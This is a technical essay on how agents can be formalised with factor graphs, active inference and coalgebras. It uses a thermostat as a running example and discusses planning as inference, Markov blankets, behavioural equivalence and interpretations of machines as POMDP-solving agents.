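In a factor graph, an agent is a probability model of everything that matters to it, including its own future actions. It chooses an action by the same kind of calculation that it uses to infer the state of its surroundings. Factor graphs therefore don't have the square decision nodes of an influence diagram, which have no rule for choosing an action until someone supplies one.

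### Factors, edges and messages

A factor graph represents a product of functions, called factors, that each depend on a few variables. In the style named after the information theorist David Forney, each factor is a node, and each variable is an edge that joins the factors containing it. An edge has only two ends, so a variable that appears in three or more factors needs an extra "equality" node, which copies the variable and forces the copies to be equal.

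With the thermostat's best rule built in, a cold room becomes warm with probability 0.9 and a warm room stays warm with probability 0.8. The variables R1, R2 and R3 are the room's state at three successive moments, starting cold. The graph is a chain with one factor for the start, one for the step from R1 to R2 and one for the step from R2 to R3. Suppose we learn that the room is warm at the third moment and want the probability that it was warm at the second.

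The sum-product algorithm computes this by passing messages along the edges. A message is a table with one number for each value of the variable on its edge. A factor's outgoing message is the product of the factor and the messages arriving on its other edges, summed over the variables on those edges. The message reaching R2 from the left is 0.1 for cold and 0.9 for warm. The message from the right is 0.9 for cold and 0.8 for warm, the chances that each would lead to the reported warmth. Multiplying the two messages gives 0.09 for cold and 0.72 for warm, which add up to 0.81, so the room was warm at the second moment with probability 0.72 / 0.81, or about 0.89. The report lowers the probability slightly, from 0.90, because a cold room would have had the heater on. The same calculation also gives the two-step probability of warmth, which is the total, 0.81.

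*A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four variables of ten values each. Summing over every combination takes about a thousand terms, while passing messages takes a few hundred. The difference is small here but grows quickly in larger models, because the work of passing messages grows in proportion to the number of factors instead of exponentially.

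### Why loops cause trouble

The same messages also solve an optimisation problem. Write f for the product of all the factors and q for any candidate distribution over the variables. The variational free energy is

F[q] = Σ q ln(q / f).

It reaches its minimum, −ln Z, when q is the correct answer, which is f divided by its total Z. In the example above, Z is 0.81, so the minimum is 0.21.

Searching through all joint distributions is as hard as listing every combination. The Bethe approximation therefore keeps only a local belief q_a for each factor and q_i for each variable, and requires these beliefs to agree where they overlap. It replaces F with the Bethe free energy,

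F_Bethe = Σ_a Σ q_a ln(q_a / f_a) + Σ_i (d_i − 1) H(q_i),

where d_i is the number of factors that contain variable i and H(q) = −Σ q ln q is the entropy, or uncertainty, of q. The last term corrects for counting the uncertainty of a shared variable more than once. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, sets out the derivation of the sum-product messages from this function.

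The approximation is exact on a chain, because P(R1, R2, R3) equals P(R1, R2) P(R2, R3) / P(R2). The same holds on any graph without loops. Around a loop, the local beliefs can agree on every overlap even though no joint distribution produces them. For example, let three rooms form a ring, where each neighbouring pair has a factor equal to 1 if the two rooms differ and 0 if they match. Three rooms with two possible temperatures can't all differ, so the true total Z is 0. But the local beliefs still agree if each room is warm with probability 1/2 and each pair is certain to differ. Their Bethe free energy is −3 ln 2 + 3 ln 2 = 0, which corresponds to a total of 1.

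Most loops cause less serious problems than this, and engineers often run message passing on loopy graphs even though the answer is approximate and the messages may never converge.

Writing the thermostat's rule as a separate factor creates a loop. The rule and the factor for the room's response both contain R1 and the heater setting H, so two edges join the same two parts of the graph. We can remove the loop by merging the two factors, as in the chain above, or by fixing R1 to the value the sensor shows. We can also leave out the rule and infer the action, which is the idea behind planning as inference.

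### The thermostat's choice as a question about probability

A thermostat that plans by inference calculates how probable each setting is, given that things turn out well. "On" and "off" each start with probability one half. The thermostat multiplies the probability of "on" by exp(−0.3), or about 0.74, to penalize running the heater. It then conditions on the room being warm at the next step.

| Room now | Weight of "on" | Weight of "off" | Probability of "on" | Best one-step rule |
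|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.5 × 0.74 × 0.9 = 0.333 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.87 | on |
| warm | 0.5 × 0.74 × 0.95 = 0.352 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.47 | off |

The more probable setting matches the best rule in both cases. A device that drew its setting at random from these probabilities would average about 0.70 per step, compared with 0.76 for the deterministic rule. But it would sometimes heat a warm room, so an observer could eventually learn the 0.95, which they could never learn by watching the deterministic thermostat.

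If an electrician crosses the wires and the factor for the room's response changes to match, the probability of "on" in a cold room drops to 0.08. A thermostat that worked this way would therefore respond as Kenton and colleagues' test of agency requires, provided something updated its model when the wiring changed.

The match with the best rule is partly luck. If running the heater cost 1, as much as warmth is worth, the best setting in a cold room would be "off", with an expected payoff of 0.1 against −0.1 for "on". The calculation would still give "on" a probability of 0.77, because conditioning takes the warmth as given and doesn't weigh its value against the cost of heating. To weigh the two, we can drop the condition and multiply the weight of warm outcomes by exp(1). The probability of "on" in the cold room is then 0.44. With the original cost of 0.3, it is 0.62 in a cold room and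 0.45 in a warm one.

### What this way of writing an agent assumes

Actions are now random variables, and goals and beliefs are both factors. Treating goals like beliefs is a deliberate choice in active inference, the best-known research programme built on this idea. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs and defines an outcome's value as the logarithm of its prior probability.

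The thermostat's factor exp(−0.3), about 0.74, could equally represent the price of electricity or a belief that heaters are on 43 per cent of the time, since 0.74 / 1.74 is about 0.43. A modeller can label one factor a goal and another a belief, but the labels don't affect the calculation. This is a problem for anyone who, like Levine with the delivery drone, wants to measure a system's goals and beliefs separately.

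Normalisation also rescales the whole distribution whenever we multiply in a new factor, which can change beliefs about things the factor doesn't mention. Suppose a thermostat with no sensor starts out giving equal probability to a cold and a warm room. If we condition on the room being warm at the next step, the probability that it is already warm rises from 0.5 to 0.66. This is wishful thinking, because the goal has changed a belief about the present without any new evidence. Adding a utility to an influence diagram can change which decision is best, but not the probability that the room is warm now.

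The edges have no causal direction. The factor for the room's response is a table of eight numbers, and messages pass through it both ways. This makes composition easier than it is for influence diagrams, where Benthall and Lujan had to add open inputs. Two factor graphs with loose edges for the same variable can be joined by sharing that edge. One can also draw a box around part of a graph and treat it as a single node, as *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent* (Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten, 2025) does with the parts of its agent's model. Summing over the edges inside the box turns it into a single factor, but the details inside are lost.

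As in causal graphs, state has no special status and is whichever edges connect one moment to the next. The interface is the set of edges the modeller leaves open for observations and actions.

### Optimism about chance events

Wishful thinking becomes more serious when an agent plans around events it can't control. Suppose the thermostat can choose between its ordinary heater, which gives a payoff of 1 for certain, and an old boiler, which gives 3 if it lights and 0 if it doesn't. The boiler lights one time in five, so its expected payoff is 0.6.

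With equal priors and payoffs written as exponential factors, the heater gets a weight of exp(1), or 2.72. The boiler gets 0.2 × exp(3) + 0.8, or 4.82, so the agent picks it with probability 0.64. The goal changes the action, but it also raises the model's probability that the boiler lights, given that the agent picks it, from 0.2 to 0.83.

The roboticist Sergey Levine described a solution in a 2018 tutorial, which is to keep the original model's dynamics fixed while searching for the best q. Inference can then change the probability of each action, but not the probability of each outcome given an action. The weights become exp(1) for the heater and exp(0.6) for the boiler, and the probability of choosing the boiler falls to 0.40.

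Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, trace much of the confusion to the phrase "planning as inference", which researchers have used for several different calculations. Marginal inference sums over all actions and outcomes, as in the table above. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference looks for the single most probable combination of actions and chance outcomes. Marginal MAP averages over chance outcomes and looks for the best fixed sequence of actions. For the thermostat, this would mean committing to "on, off, off" in advance, when a thermostat is supposed to respond to the room's temperature.

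Planning properly means finding the best rule for reacting to each state. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that this is a further type of inference, which differs from the others only in how the entropy terms enter the free energy. Compared with marginal inference, it leaves out the reward for keeping actions random. On a simple chain, the message passed backwards in time becomes

m(x_t) = max over a of Σ P(x_{t+1} | x_t, a) m(x_{t+1}).

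It maximizes over the agent's actions and averages over next states, which the agent doesn't control. This is value iteration, the standard exact method for such problems.

Taking the maximum doesn't by itself stop the method from favouring the old boiler, because taking the exponential of payoffs still gives extra weight to large but unlikely ones. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues therefore multiply every payoff by a number λ before taking the exponential. As λ approaches zero, the method maximises the ordinary expected payoff. In the boiler example, it chooses the ordinary heater once λ is below about 0.45.

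In tests on 5,000 small random problems, an approximate version for loopy graphs chose better actions than even exact versions of the older types of inference when the dynamics were highly random. When the dynamics were almost deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because without randomness they amount to planning, while the new method still had approximation error. In another test, the agent could accept a lower reward to make its environment need fewer reactions. The new method kept reacting and earned 1, while a strong planner based on marginal MAP gave up the ability to react and earned 0.33.

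*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) puts a probability distribution over whole policies instead of conditioning on success. Policies with a higher expected return get more weight. For the thermostat, that would be a distribution over its four possible rules. This would not overstate how well the boiler works, because the method averages over chance outcomes before it weights the policies.

### Putting the one-way arrows back

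An ordinary factor graph can represent what follows from seeing the heater on, but it has no operation for switching the heater on from outside. One remedy is to add gates, which are switches that either include a factor or drop it. An intervention on H uses two gates. One controls the thermostat's rule, and the other controls a second factor, "H = on", which is included when the rule is dropped. Observing the positions of these switches then has the effect of an intervention. John Winn's 2012 paper *Causality with Gates* showed that gated graphs cover the rules of Pearl's calculus for interventions, and that standard message passing works on them.

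The modeller still has to know which factor to put behind the gate. The joint probabilities of R1 and H can be split into either P(R1) P(H | R1) or P(H) P(R1 | H), but only the first split has a factor that represents the thermostat's rule.

Engineers who build agents from factor graphs have had to make similar additions, which restore a little of the direction that factor graphs leave out. An agent that imagines a warm room while planning shouldn't become more confident that its heater works. Kouw and colleagues prevent this with a directed edge, which passes what the agent has learned into the planning part of the graph and passes nothing back. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, gives each imagined step its own frozen copy of the agent's current beliefs about how the world works.

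### Agents that want to find things out

Planning as inference gives an agent no reason to look around before acting. Active inference, which grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, adds one. It scores a plan u by its expected free energy,

G(u) = Σ q(x | u) ln[q(x | u) / p̂(x)] + Σ q(x | u) H[q(y | x)],

where x is the future state, y is the future observation and p̂ is the distribution of states that the agent prefers. The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. The second, called ambiguity, measures how uninformative the agent's observations would be in the states it expects to reach. For agents that are still learning how the world works, a third term, novelty, is subtracted to favour plans that would teach them more.

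Risk differs from a negative payoff. If warmth is worth 1, the usual conversion gives a preferred probability of warmth of e / (e + 1), or 0.73. If heating is free and the room is already warm, the predicted chance of warmth might be 0.95 with the heater on and 0.8 with it off. The risk is then 0.16 with the heater on and 0.01 with it off, so the agent leaves it off, because 0.8 is closer to 0.73. That makes sense if p̂ describes how often the agent is usually warm, but not if p̂ is meant to represent a payoff.

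Active inference planners have usually scored candidate plans one at a time or searched a tree of them, which becomes impractical over long horizons. Message passing is an alternative, which *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) used to plan in a small maze. Nuijten and colleagues (2025) build the desire for information into the model by adding two factors called epistemic priors. One multiplies each plan's probability by exp(H[q(x | u)]), and the other multiplies each state's probability by exp(−H[q(y | x)]). Minimising the ordinary variational free energy of the enlarged model then minimises the sum of the expected value of G and a penalty for beliefs that stray from the original model.

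The new factors depend on q, which the algorithm has yet to find. It therefore starts from an uninformative guess for q, computes the factors, passes messages to get a better q, and repeats. Nuijten and colleagues have no proof that this converges, though it did in the examples they plotted.

They compared agents with and without epistemic priors in two environments whose dynamics the agents already knew. The first was a gridworld with noisy observations. Its shortest route to the goal crossed cells where the agent might fall into a trap, and a longer route avoided them. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a trap. Over 100 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors took the longer route every time and averaged 1.00, while the agent without them took the shortest route and averaged 0.22.

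The second environment was a 4×4 door-key task from the Minigrid suite, in which the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal while seeing only part of the grid at a time. Over 200 episodes, the average reward was 0.92 with epistemic priors and 0.82 without them, and the average time until the key came into view fell from 2.0 steps to 1.28 when the priors were included.

The gridworld result is clear, but its explanation is less so. Nuijten and colleagues say that the epistemic priors penalise uncertain transitions, yet the factor they attach to plans gives more weight to plans with uncertain outcomes. They also switched both factors on and off together, so we can't tell from the scores which of them kept the agent out of the traps. The agent without epistemic priors was an ordinary optimistic planner, so removing its optimism might have been enough to keep it out of the traps.

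*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) makes a comparison that can separate these explanations by adding a third agent, which has Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' correction for optimism but no epistemic priors. All three agents use gradient descent instead of message passing.

| Test | Epistemic priors | Correction for optimism only | Neither |
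|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, success rate | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Reactivity Maze, mean reward | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| DoorKey-8x8, success rate | 89% | 89% | 4% |

In the T-maze, the reward is in one of two arms, and a cue in a side location shows which. Only the agent with epistemic priors went to look at the cue, and the other two guessed. The Reactivity Maze adds random movements, a penalty for consulting the cue and a safe exit worth 0.33. There the agent with epistemic priors also beat a standard active inference planner, which averaged 0.56. That planner scores fixed sequences of actions, so it couldn't take into account that it would react to what the cue showed.

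In the larger door-key task, epistemic priors gave no benefit beyond the correction for optimism. Nuijten and colleagues point out that an agent comes across the key and the door while moving around, so it has little need to search for information. An objective that favors seeking information seems to matter when the information lies off the path to the goal. In other tasks, much of the advantage over plain planning as inference may come from removing optimism.

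The choice of approximation can also remove curiosity by accident. Waldeck considers agents that have to learn how their own sensors and actuators work. The usual shortcut makes beliefs about these parameters independent of the observations the agent imagines while planning. Imagined observations then can't change those beliefs, so the expected gain in knowledge is exactly zero and the novelty term vanishes. Waldeck's frozen copies keep the connection within each step but prevent imagined evidence from building up across steps. In two grid tasks where only a planner that learned the model could find the safe route, the resulting agent reached the goal in every episode. However, the agent can count the same information as new at several steps of one plan. Waldeck limits this by replanning after each real step.

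### The case for building robots this way

Kouw and colleagues tested a factor-graph agent on a simulated robot that had to learn its own dynamics while driving to a target. A standard controller using the same model drove at full power and arrived sooner, but had trouble stopping exactly on the target. The factor-graph agent, which used active inference, began with small movements, sped up as it became more certain of their effects, and ended up closer to the target. The system was linear and the agent planned only three steps ahead, so the test is stronger evidence about caution under uncertainty than about difficult control.

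De Vries argues that the approach suits robots because message passing is local. A node needs to update only when an incoming message changes. If a sensor fails, the effects can stay in its part of the graph. If a deadline arrives early, the robot can act on the beliefs it already has. When the battery runs low, the robot can send fewer messages or use cruder approximations at some nodes. Perception, learning and planning all use the same operation, so there are fewer separately designed modules to connect.

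These are plausible reasons to try it, but De Vries offers no benchmark comparisons and describes the engineering case as largely unvalidated outside small experiments. Stopping early is also safe only if the unfinished beliefs are good enough to act on, which is hard to guarantee on a loopy graph.

### Is a Markov blanket a boundary?

De Vries also argues that such agents can nest. Under certain conditions, one could describe a team of robot footballers as a single larger agent, whose sensors and controls are those that interact with the pitch and the opponents. Active inference uses a Markov blanket to define the boundary of an agent of any size.

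A Markov blanket, a term from Pearl's work on probabilistic models, is a set of variables that, once known, makes the rest of the model irrelevant to a given group of variables. On a factor graph, the variables outside the group that share a factor with one of its members form a Markov blanket. In active inference, the agent's blanket consists of its sensory states y and control states u, and its internal states s must be independent of the external states x given y and u. De Vries writes that this condition picks out one part of a larger system as the agent. With further assumptions about random motion and a stable long-run distribution, the internal and control states tend to move towards more probable configurations, and one can interpret the internal states as beliefs about the outside world. De Vries acknowledges that the dynamics do not require this interpretation.

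Blankets are easy to find, even around things nobody would call agents. In the chain of three room temperatures, R1 and R3 form a blanket around R2, the temperature at the second moment. Blankets also depend on which variables we choose to include. If we add the sensor's reading to a model of the thermostat, the reading joins the blanket around the heater setting, although nothing in the room has changed.

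Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made this kind of objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They distinguished "Pearl blankets", which are a tool for reasoning within a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and their environments. They argued that the mathematics supports only Pearl blankets, that inferring Friston blankets from them takes extra assumptions about what the model represents, and that much of the literature had made this inference without defending it.

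If the outside of a cell can affect the inside only through the membrane, that is a physical fact whoever draws the graph, but it doesn't guarantee that the inside and outside are independent given the state of the membrane. In the thermostat that waits for two cold readings, the stored reading has no direct contact with the walls of the house. But if the current reading is warm and the stored one is cold, the walls are probably still cold, so the stored reading carries information about them that the current reading and setting do not. Any agent that remembers something useful about the part of the world it can't currently sense will break the condition in the same way. In *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found that, in simple linear systems, the required conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters.

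Defenders can avoid the problem of memory by conditioning on the whole history of readings and settings, because that history already includes the stored reading. Beck and Ramstead take this kind of approach in a derivation that de Vries describes. Their derivation starts from a principle for assigning probabilities to histories, assumes a blanket, and does not rely on Friston's physical postulates.

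Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston conceded more in another reply, *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, also from 2022. They argued that the free energy principle is a way of modelling systems *as if* they were modelling their surroundings. On that reading, the principle was only ever offered as a model, so it doesn't mistake a model for the thing modelled.

This seems a good answer to the charge of confusion, but accepting it means no longer expecting to identify agents from blankets alone. That matters little to a robot's designer, who has already decided which signals are sensors and which are controls. But someone looking for agents in an unlabelled system will find many blankets and need some other reason to prefer one.

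## Coalgebras: an agent is whatever an outside observer can distinguish by its behaviour

Researchers who use coalgebras start from a system whose inputs and outputs someone has already fixed, so they don't search for an agent's boundary. They ask what an outsider could learn by supplying inputs and recording outputs. If no outsider could tell two systems apart this way, the two have the same behaviour, whatever goes on inside them.

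The idea comes from computer science, where engineers often need to know whether they can swap one program for another without users noticing. Jan Rutten's *Universal Coalgebra* (2000) is the standard general treatment. Some researchers who apply the idea to agents study what they call "as-if" agency. For them, calling a system an agent means giving an interpretation that fits its behaviour, and several interpretations may fit equally well.

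### One thermostat, two state counts

A coalgebra is a set of states S with a function from S to F(S), where F is a functor from sets to sets that specifies what can happen in one step. If F(S) = S, each state has a next state and no output. If F(S) = O × S^I, where S^I is the set of functions from I to S, each state has one output from the set O, and a next state for every input in the set I. These coalgebras are Moore machines. If F(S) = (O × S)^I, each state has both an output and a next state for every input, so the output can depend on the current input. These are Mealy machines.

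For the thermostat, I is {cold, warm} and O is {on, off}. As a Mealy machine it needs only one state, in which "cold" gives "on", "warm" gives "off" and nothing else changes. As a Moore machine it needs two, because a single state can only ever show one output:

| State | Output | Next state if cold | Next state if warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| heating | on | heating | idle |
| idle | off | heating | idle |

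The Moore thermostat's state stores the last reading, while the Mealy thermostat stores nothing. A thermostat that waits for two cold readings in a row needs two states as a Mealy machine and three as a Moore machine. So how much memory a thermostat has depends on the choice of F.

The extra state comes from a difference in timing. A Moore machine shows its output before it receives the next input, so a reading can only affect later outputs. If the room and the thermostat were both Mealy machines, each one's output could depend on the other's at the same instant, and we would again get the circular equations of the heater that never fails, which have no solution. Making one of them a Moore machine removes the circularity. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, use a Moore machine for the agent and a Mealy machine for its environment, but they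 add that nothing about Moore machines is inherently agent-like. For a thermostat that reacts at once, it seems more natural to make the thermostat the Mealy machine and the room the Moore machine.

### Homomorphisms, bisimulations and the final coalgebra

Suppose a thermostat also counts cold readings but never displays the count. Its states are pairs such as (heating, 7). We can map this machine to the ordinary Moore thermostat by dropping the count. This keeps the output the same, and we reach the same state whether we drop the count before or after applying a reading. A function between the states of two coalgebras that preserves outputs and transitions in this way is a homomorphism.

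A bisimulation is a relation, rather than a function, between the states of two machines. For Moore machines, related states must show the same output, and every input must take them to related states. The relation that pairs "heating" with every (heating, n) and "idle" with every (idle, n) is a bisimulation. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) gives a general definition, in which the set of related pairs must itself form a coalgebra and the two functions that pick out the first and second members of each pair must be homomorphisms.

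Many types of coalgebra also have a final coalgebra, which receives exactly one homomorphism from every coalgebra of that type. For Moore machines, its states are all the functions from finite sequences of inputs to outputs. The homomorphism sends each state of a machine to the function that gives the machine's output after each input sequence, starting from that state. The function for "heating" gives "on" for the empty sequence and for every sequence that ends in "cold", and "off" for every sequence that ends in "warm". The function for "idle" differs only in giving "off" for the empty sequence. The state (heating, 7) is sent to the same function as "heating", so the two states are behaviourally equivalent. For the functors in this section, two states are behaviourally equivalent exactly when some bisimulation relates them.

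The final coalgebra for F(S) = S has a single element, because an observer can't distinguish between systems without outputs. If we join a deterministic thermostat to a deterministic room and hide the signals between them, the combined system has no outputs, so it is behaviourally equivalent to a rock.

### Two coin machines

Chance makes it harder to define when two machines behave the same. Write D(X) for the set of probability distributions over X that give positive probability to only finitely many members. A stochastic Moore machine is then a coalgebra S → D(O) × D(S)^I. The final coalgebra of that functor, the obvious tool for defining sameness, separates some machines that no observer could tell apart. For example, suppose one machine tosses a coin under a cup and lifts the cup one step later, while another waits one step and then tosses the coin in the open. They look the same from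 outside, but the final coalgebra separates them because only the first passes through a state in which the result is settled but still hidden.

The usual remedy is determinisation. Its oldest form replaces an automaton that could be in any of several states with a deterministic one whose current state is the set of those possible states. For machines that involve chance, the new states are probability distributions over the old ones. *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (Baltieri and Virgo, 2026) shows that the result depends on whether we start from Moore or Mealy machines.

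Two simple machines, worked out here from their definitions, show the difference. Their only input is a clock tick. The tossing machine has one state and tosses a fair coin at every step. The repeating machine tosses once and repeats the result forever. It has one state that always outputs 0 and another that always outputs 1, and it starts in each with probability 1/2.

| | Tossing machine | Repeating machine |
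|---|---|---|
| Chance that step 1 shows 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that step 2 shows 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that both show 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that step 2 shows 0, given that step 1 did | 1/2 | 1 |

Moore determinisation averages the outputs and the transitions separately. The repeating machine's average output is an even chance of 0 or 1. Each of its states leads back to itself, so the distribution over states stays half and half, and so does the output at every later step. The tossing machine also gives an even chance at every step. The Moore semantics assigns a distribution over the current output to each finite sequence of inputs, so a behaviour is a function I* → D(O). The two coin machines have the same function, so they have the same behaviour under this semantics.

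A Mealy machine draws its output and next state together from a joint distribution. For the repeating machine, the pair is (0, the state that outputs 0) with probability 1/2 and (1, the state that outputs 1) with probability 1/2. Determinisation splits this joint distribution into the probability of each output and the distribution of the next state given that output. After a 0, the repeating machine is certainly in the state that outputs 0, so the probability of two zeros is 1/2 × 1, compared with 1/2 × 1/2 for the tossing machine. A behaviour now consists of a function I^n → D(O^n) for each length n, where outputs never depend on later inputs.

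This split is Bayesian updating, which is easier to see when the coins are less extreme. Suppose a machine picks one of two coins at random and keeps tossing it. One coin lands 0 with probability 3/4, the other with probability 1/4. After a single 0, the probability that the machine picked the coin that favours 0 rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the probability of another 0 from 1/2 to 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4, or 5/8. Baltieri and Virgo prove that determinising a stochastic Mealy machine always gives the machine whose states are beliefs about the original state and whose transitions follow Bayes' theorem. Engineers already used that machine to plan when they could see only part of a system's state.

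The Moore version suits the problem it came from. A probabilistic automaton reads a whole word before accepting or rejecting it, so only the final output matters and there are no earlier outputs to condition on. An agent, however, sees every output and can react to it. Suppose one sensor reads "cold" or "warm" at random each time, with equal probability, and another is stuck at one of the two readings, equally likely to be either. Both are useless, but only the stuck sensor can be recognised by its repeated readings, and an agent might want to replace it.

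Moore machines can support Bayesian updating, provided the construction keeps track of how the output and the next state vary together. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) also starts from stochastic Moore machines, but it conditions on each output before averaging the transitions, and Bayes' theorem appears again.

### Does a brain have to copy the world?

The difference between the two semantics matters for predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts when the predictions fail. Some of the theory's supporters write as if the brain's implicit model must share the environment's structure. Others reply that a much simpler model can serve the organism just as well. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* supports the second view by treating the environment and the model as stochastic Moore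 machines and examining when they are behaviourally equivalent.

The paper discusses three versions of equivalence. Comparing the machines state by state is too strict, for much the same reason as with the coin under the cup. Comparing how beliefs about the two machines evolve, with the observations summed out, is too loose, because nothing is then visible from outside, so the final coalgebra has one element and every model is equivalent to every environment. The paper's preferred version compares the machines after Moore determinisation, so a model is good enough if it gives the right distribution of observations now and after any sequence of actions.

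But this version appears to treat the two coin machines as equivalent. A brain that modelled a stuck sensor as a series of fresh coin tosses would pass the test, even though it would keep guessing wrong half the time about a signal it could have predicted perfectly after one reading. That seems a serious drawback for a theory about minimising prediction error. Comparing whole sequences of observations, as the Mealy semantics does, would avoid the problem and still let a simple model match a complicated world.

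### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

Nothing so far makes a machine an agent. Taking Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and he recommended it where it predicts better than physics does. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead ask whether someone who knows exactly how a machine works can consistently assign beliefs and goals to its physical states.

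The machine is a Moore machine with a set of states M. It may change state at random, but its output ω(m) is a fixed function of its state m. The interpreter supplies a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a decision problem with hidden states, actions, observations and rewards. The interpreter also supplies an interpretation map ψ, which sends each state m to a probability distribution ψ(m) over the hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

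1. Whenever an input i takes the machine from m to m′, ψ(m′) is the distribution that Bayes' theorem gives for someone who believed ψ(m), took the action ω(m) and observed i.
2. The output ω(m) is the best action for someone who believes ψ(m) and wants to maximise the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards discounted.

If the interpreter's model gives an input zero probability, the machine may respond to it in any way. Biehl and Virgo propose to call the machine and the POMDP together an agent.

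They use a well-known problem from the operations researcher Edward Sondik to show that such machines exist. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which the interpreter reads as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine outputs action 1 when this number is below about 0.119 and action 2 when it is above. At 0, the interpreter takes the machine to be certain that the hidden state is 2. Input 1 then moves the machine's state to 0.25, the probability that Bayes' theorem gives for Sondik's numbers.

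The two-state thermostat also qualifies if the hidden state is the room's temperature, the sensor reports it accurately, and the wiring and payoffs are the ordinary ones. An observer can then interpret "heating" as certainty that the room is cold and "idle" as certainty that it is warm. Each sensor reading moves the thermostat to the state with the correct belief, and the setting it shows there is the best one.

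The interpretation depends only on the machine, so it still holds when the electrician crosses the wires. On this account the thermostat is still an agent, but it has a false belief about what its heater does. By contrast, it failed Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agents because it keeps its rule when the wiring changes. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not correct. The hidden states and rewards need exist only in the interpreter's mathematics.

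The drawback of this freedom is that we can give the same thermostat a quite different mind, and no observation could show which of the two it has. Suppose it wants the room to be cold and believes that the wires are crossed. In a cold room, it expects "on" to keep the room cold with probability 0.9, which gives an expected payoff of 0.6 after the deduction for running the heater, compared with 0.1 for "off". In a warm room, it expects 0.05 from "off" and −0.1 from "on". So it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, like any other thermostat. It makes the same choices if it also considers future payoffs, with each step's payoff counting half as much as the one before.

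Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition requires exactly Bayesian updating, so it excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' theorem. They also present rational agents with beliefs and goals as only one kind of agent, and POMDPs as only one way of making goals precise.

### Judging by behaviour alone

McGregor and colleagues work only with behaviour, whereas an interpretation map requires access to the machine's internal states. Their basic object, a transducer, consists of a probability distribution over outputs and, for every output that can occur and every input that might follow, another transducer that describes the behaviour from then on. The definition is circular, but harmlessly so, because it unfolds one step at a time and requires no base case. In coalgebraic terms, transducers are the elements of a final coalgebra. Moving from one transducer to the next means conditioning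 on the system's latest output and input.

A policy is a transducer that takes in sensor readings and puts out actions. A teleo-environment takes in actions and puts out sensor readings, along with a signal that is either "success" or "nothing". The policy never receives this signal. McGregor and colleagues call a policy optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to achieve at least one success. An observer may then attribute to the system a belief in that environment and the goal of succeeding in it.

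The attributed beliefs change at each step as if success has not happened yet, even if it has. If a policy is optimal for an environment, what remains of the policy after one step is optimal for an environment updated on the action, the sensor reading and the assumption that success has not happened yet. Suppose a castaway lights signal fires and can't tell whether a ship has seen one. If a ship has, nothing the castaway does next matters, so it makes sense to plan as if none has. McGregor and colleagues also show that an observer can always avoid this assumption by switching to an environment in which success happens at most once, where ordinary updating on actions and readings is enough.

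Their most striking theorem is that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, meaning that every other policy does worse there.

A random policy can't be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of other policies. Its probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture. Conversely, to show that a given deterministic policy is uniquely optimal in some environment, McGregor and colleagues build an environment around it. For the thermostat, the environment could send "cold" and "warm" at random and give a one in ten chance of success at every step until a setting departs from the thermostat's rule, after which success is impossible. A thermostat that keeps to its rule eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of breaking the rule before it has succeeded, so it does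 worse.

The theorem covers policies without limits on memory or computation, and such limits can change the result. McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. In its simplest form, a driver has to take the second of two exits but can't tell them apart or remember having passed one. A driver who always turns off takes the first exit, and one who never turns off misses both. The uniquely optimal policy without memory is random. It turns off with probability 1/2 at each exit and succeeds one time in four.

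Limited memory can also stop the attributed beliefs from updating properly. In another example, the environment requires a special opening move and then rewards a machine for copying signals. If a machine has only as many memory states as there are signals, it must reserve one state to make the opening move reliably, so it copies less well afterwards. A second machine of the same size could copy almost perfectly but would hardly ever make the opening move. The first machine is better when judged from the start of the game, but the second is better after the opening move, so the policy that was optimal at the start is no longer optimal for the rest of the game.

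### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Cyberneticists asked a related question long before anyone used coalgebras for it. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". By a model they meant roughly a simplified copy, in which the regulator's behaviour mirrors that of whatever it controls. Virgo and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't establish what the title claims, because it covers only regulators that are not, in Conant and Ashby's phrase, unnecessarily complex. Researchers in artificial life have also built many simple robots that do their jobs without any apparent model.

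Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem with a similar slogan. Their agent is a deterministic Moore machine with states X, and its environment is a deterministic Mealy machine with states Y. An observer chooses a "good set" G of pairs (x, y) to represent the goal. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R inside G that the joint system never leaves once it is there.

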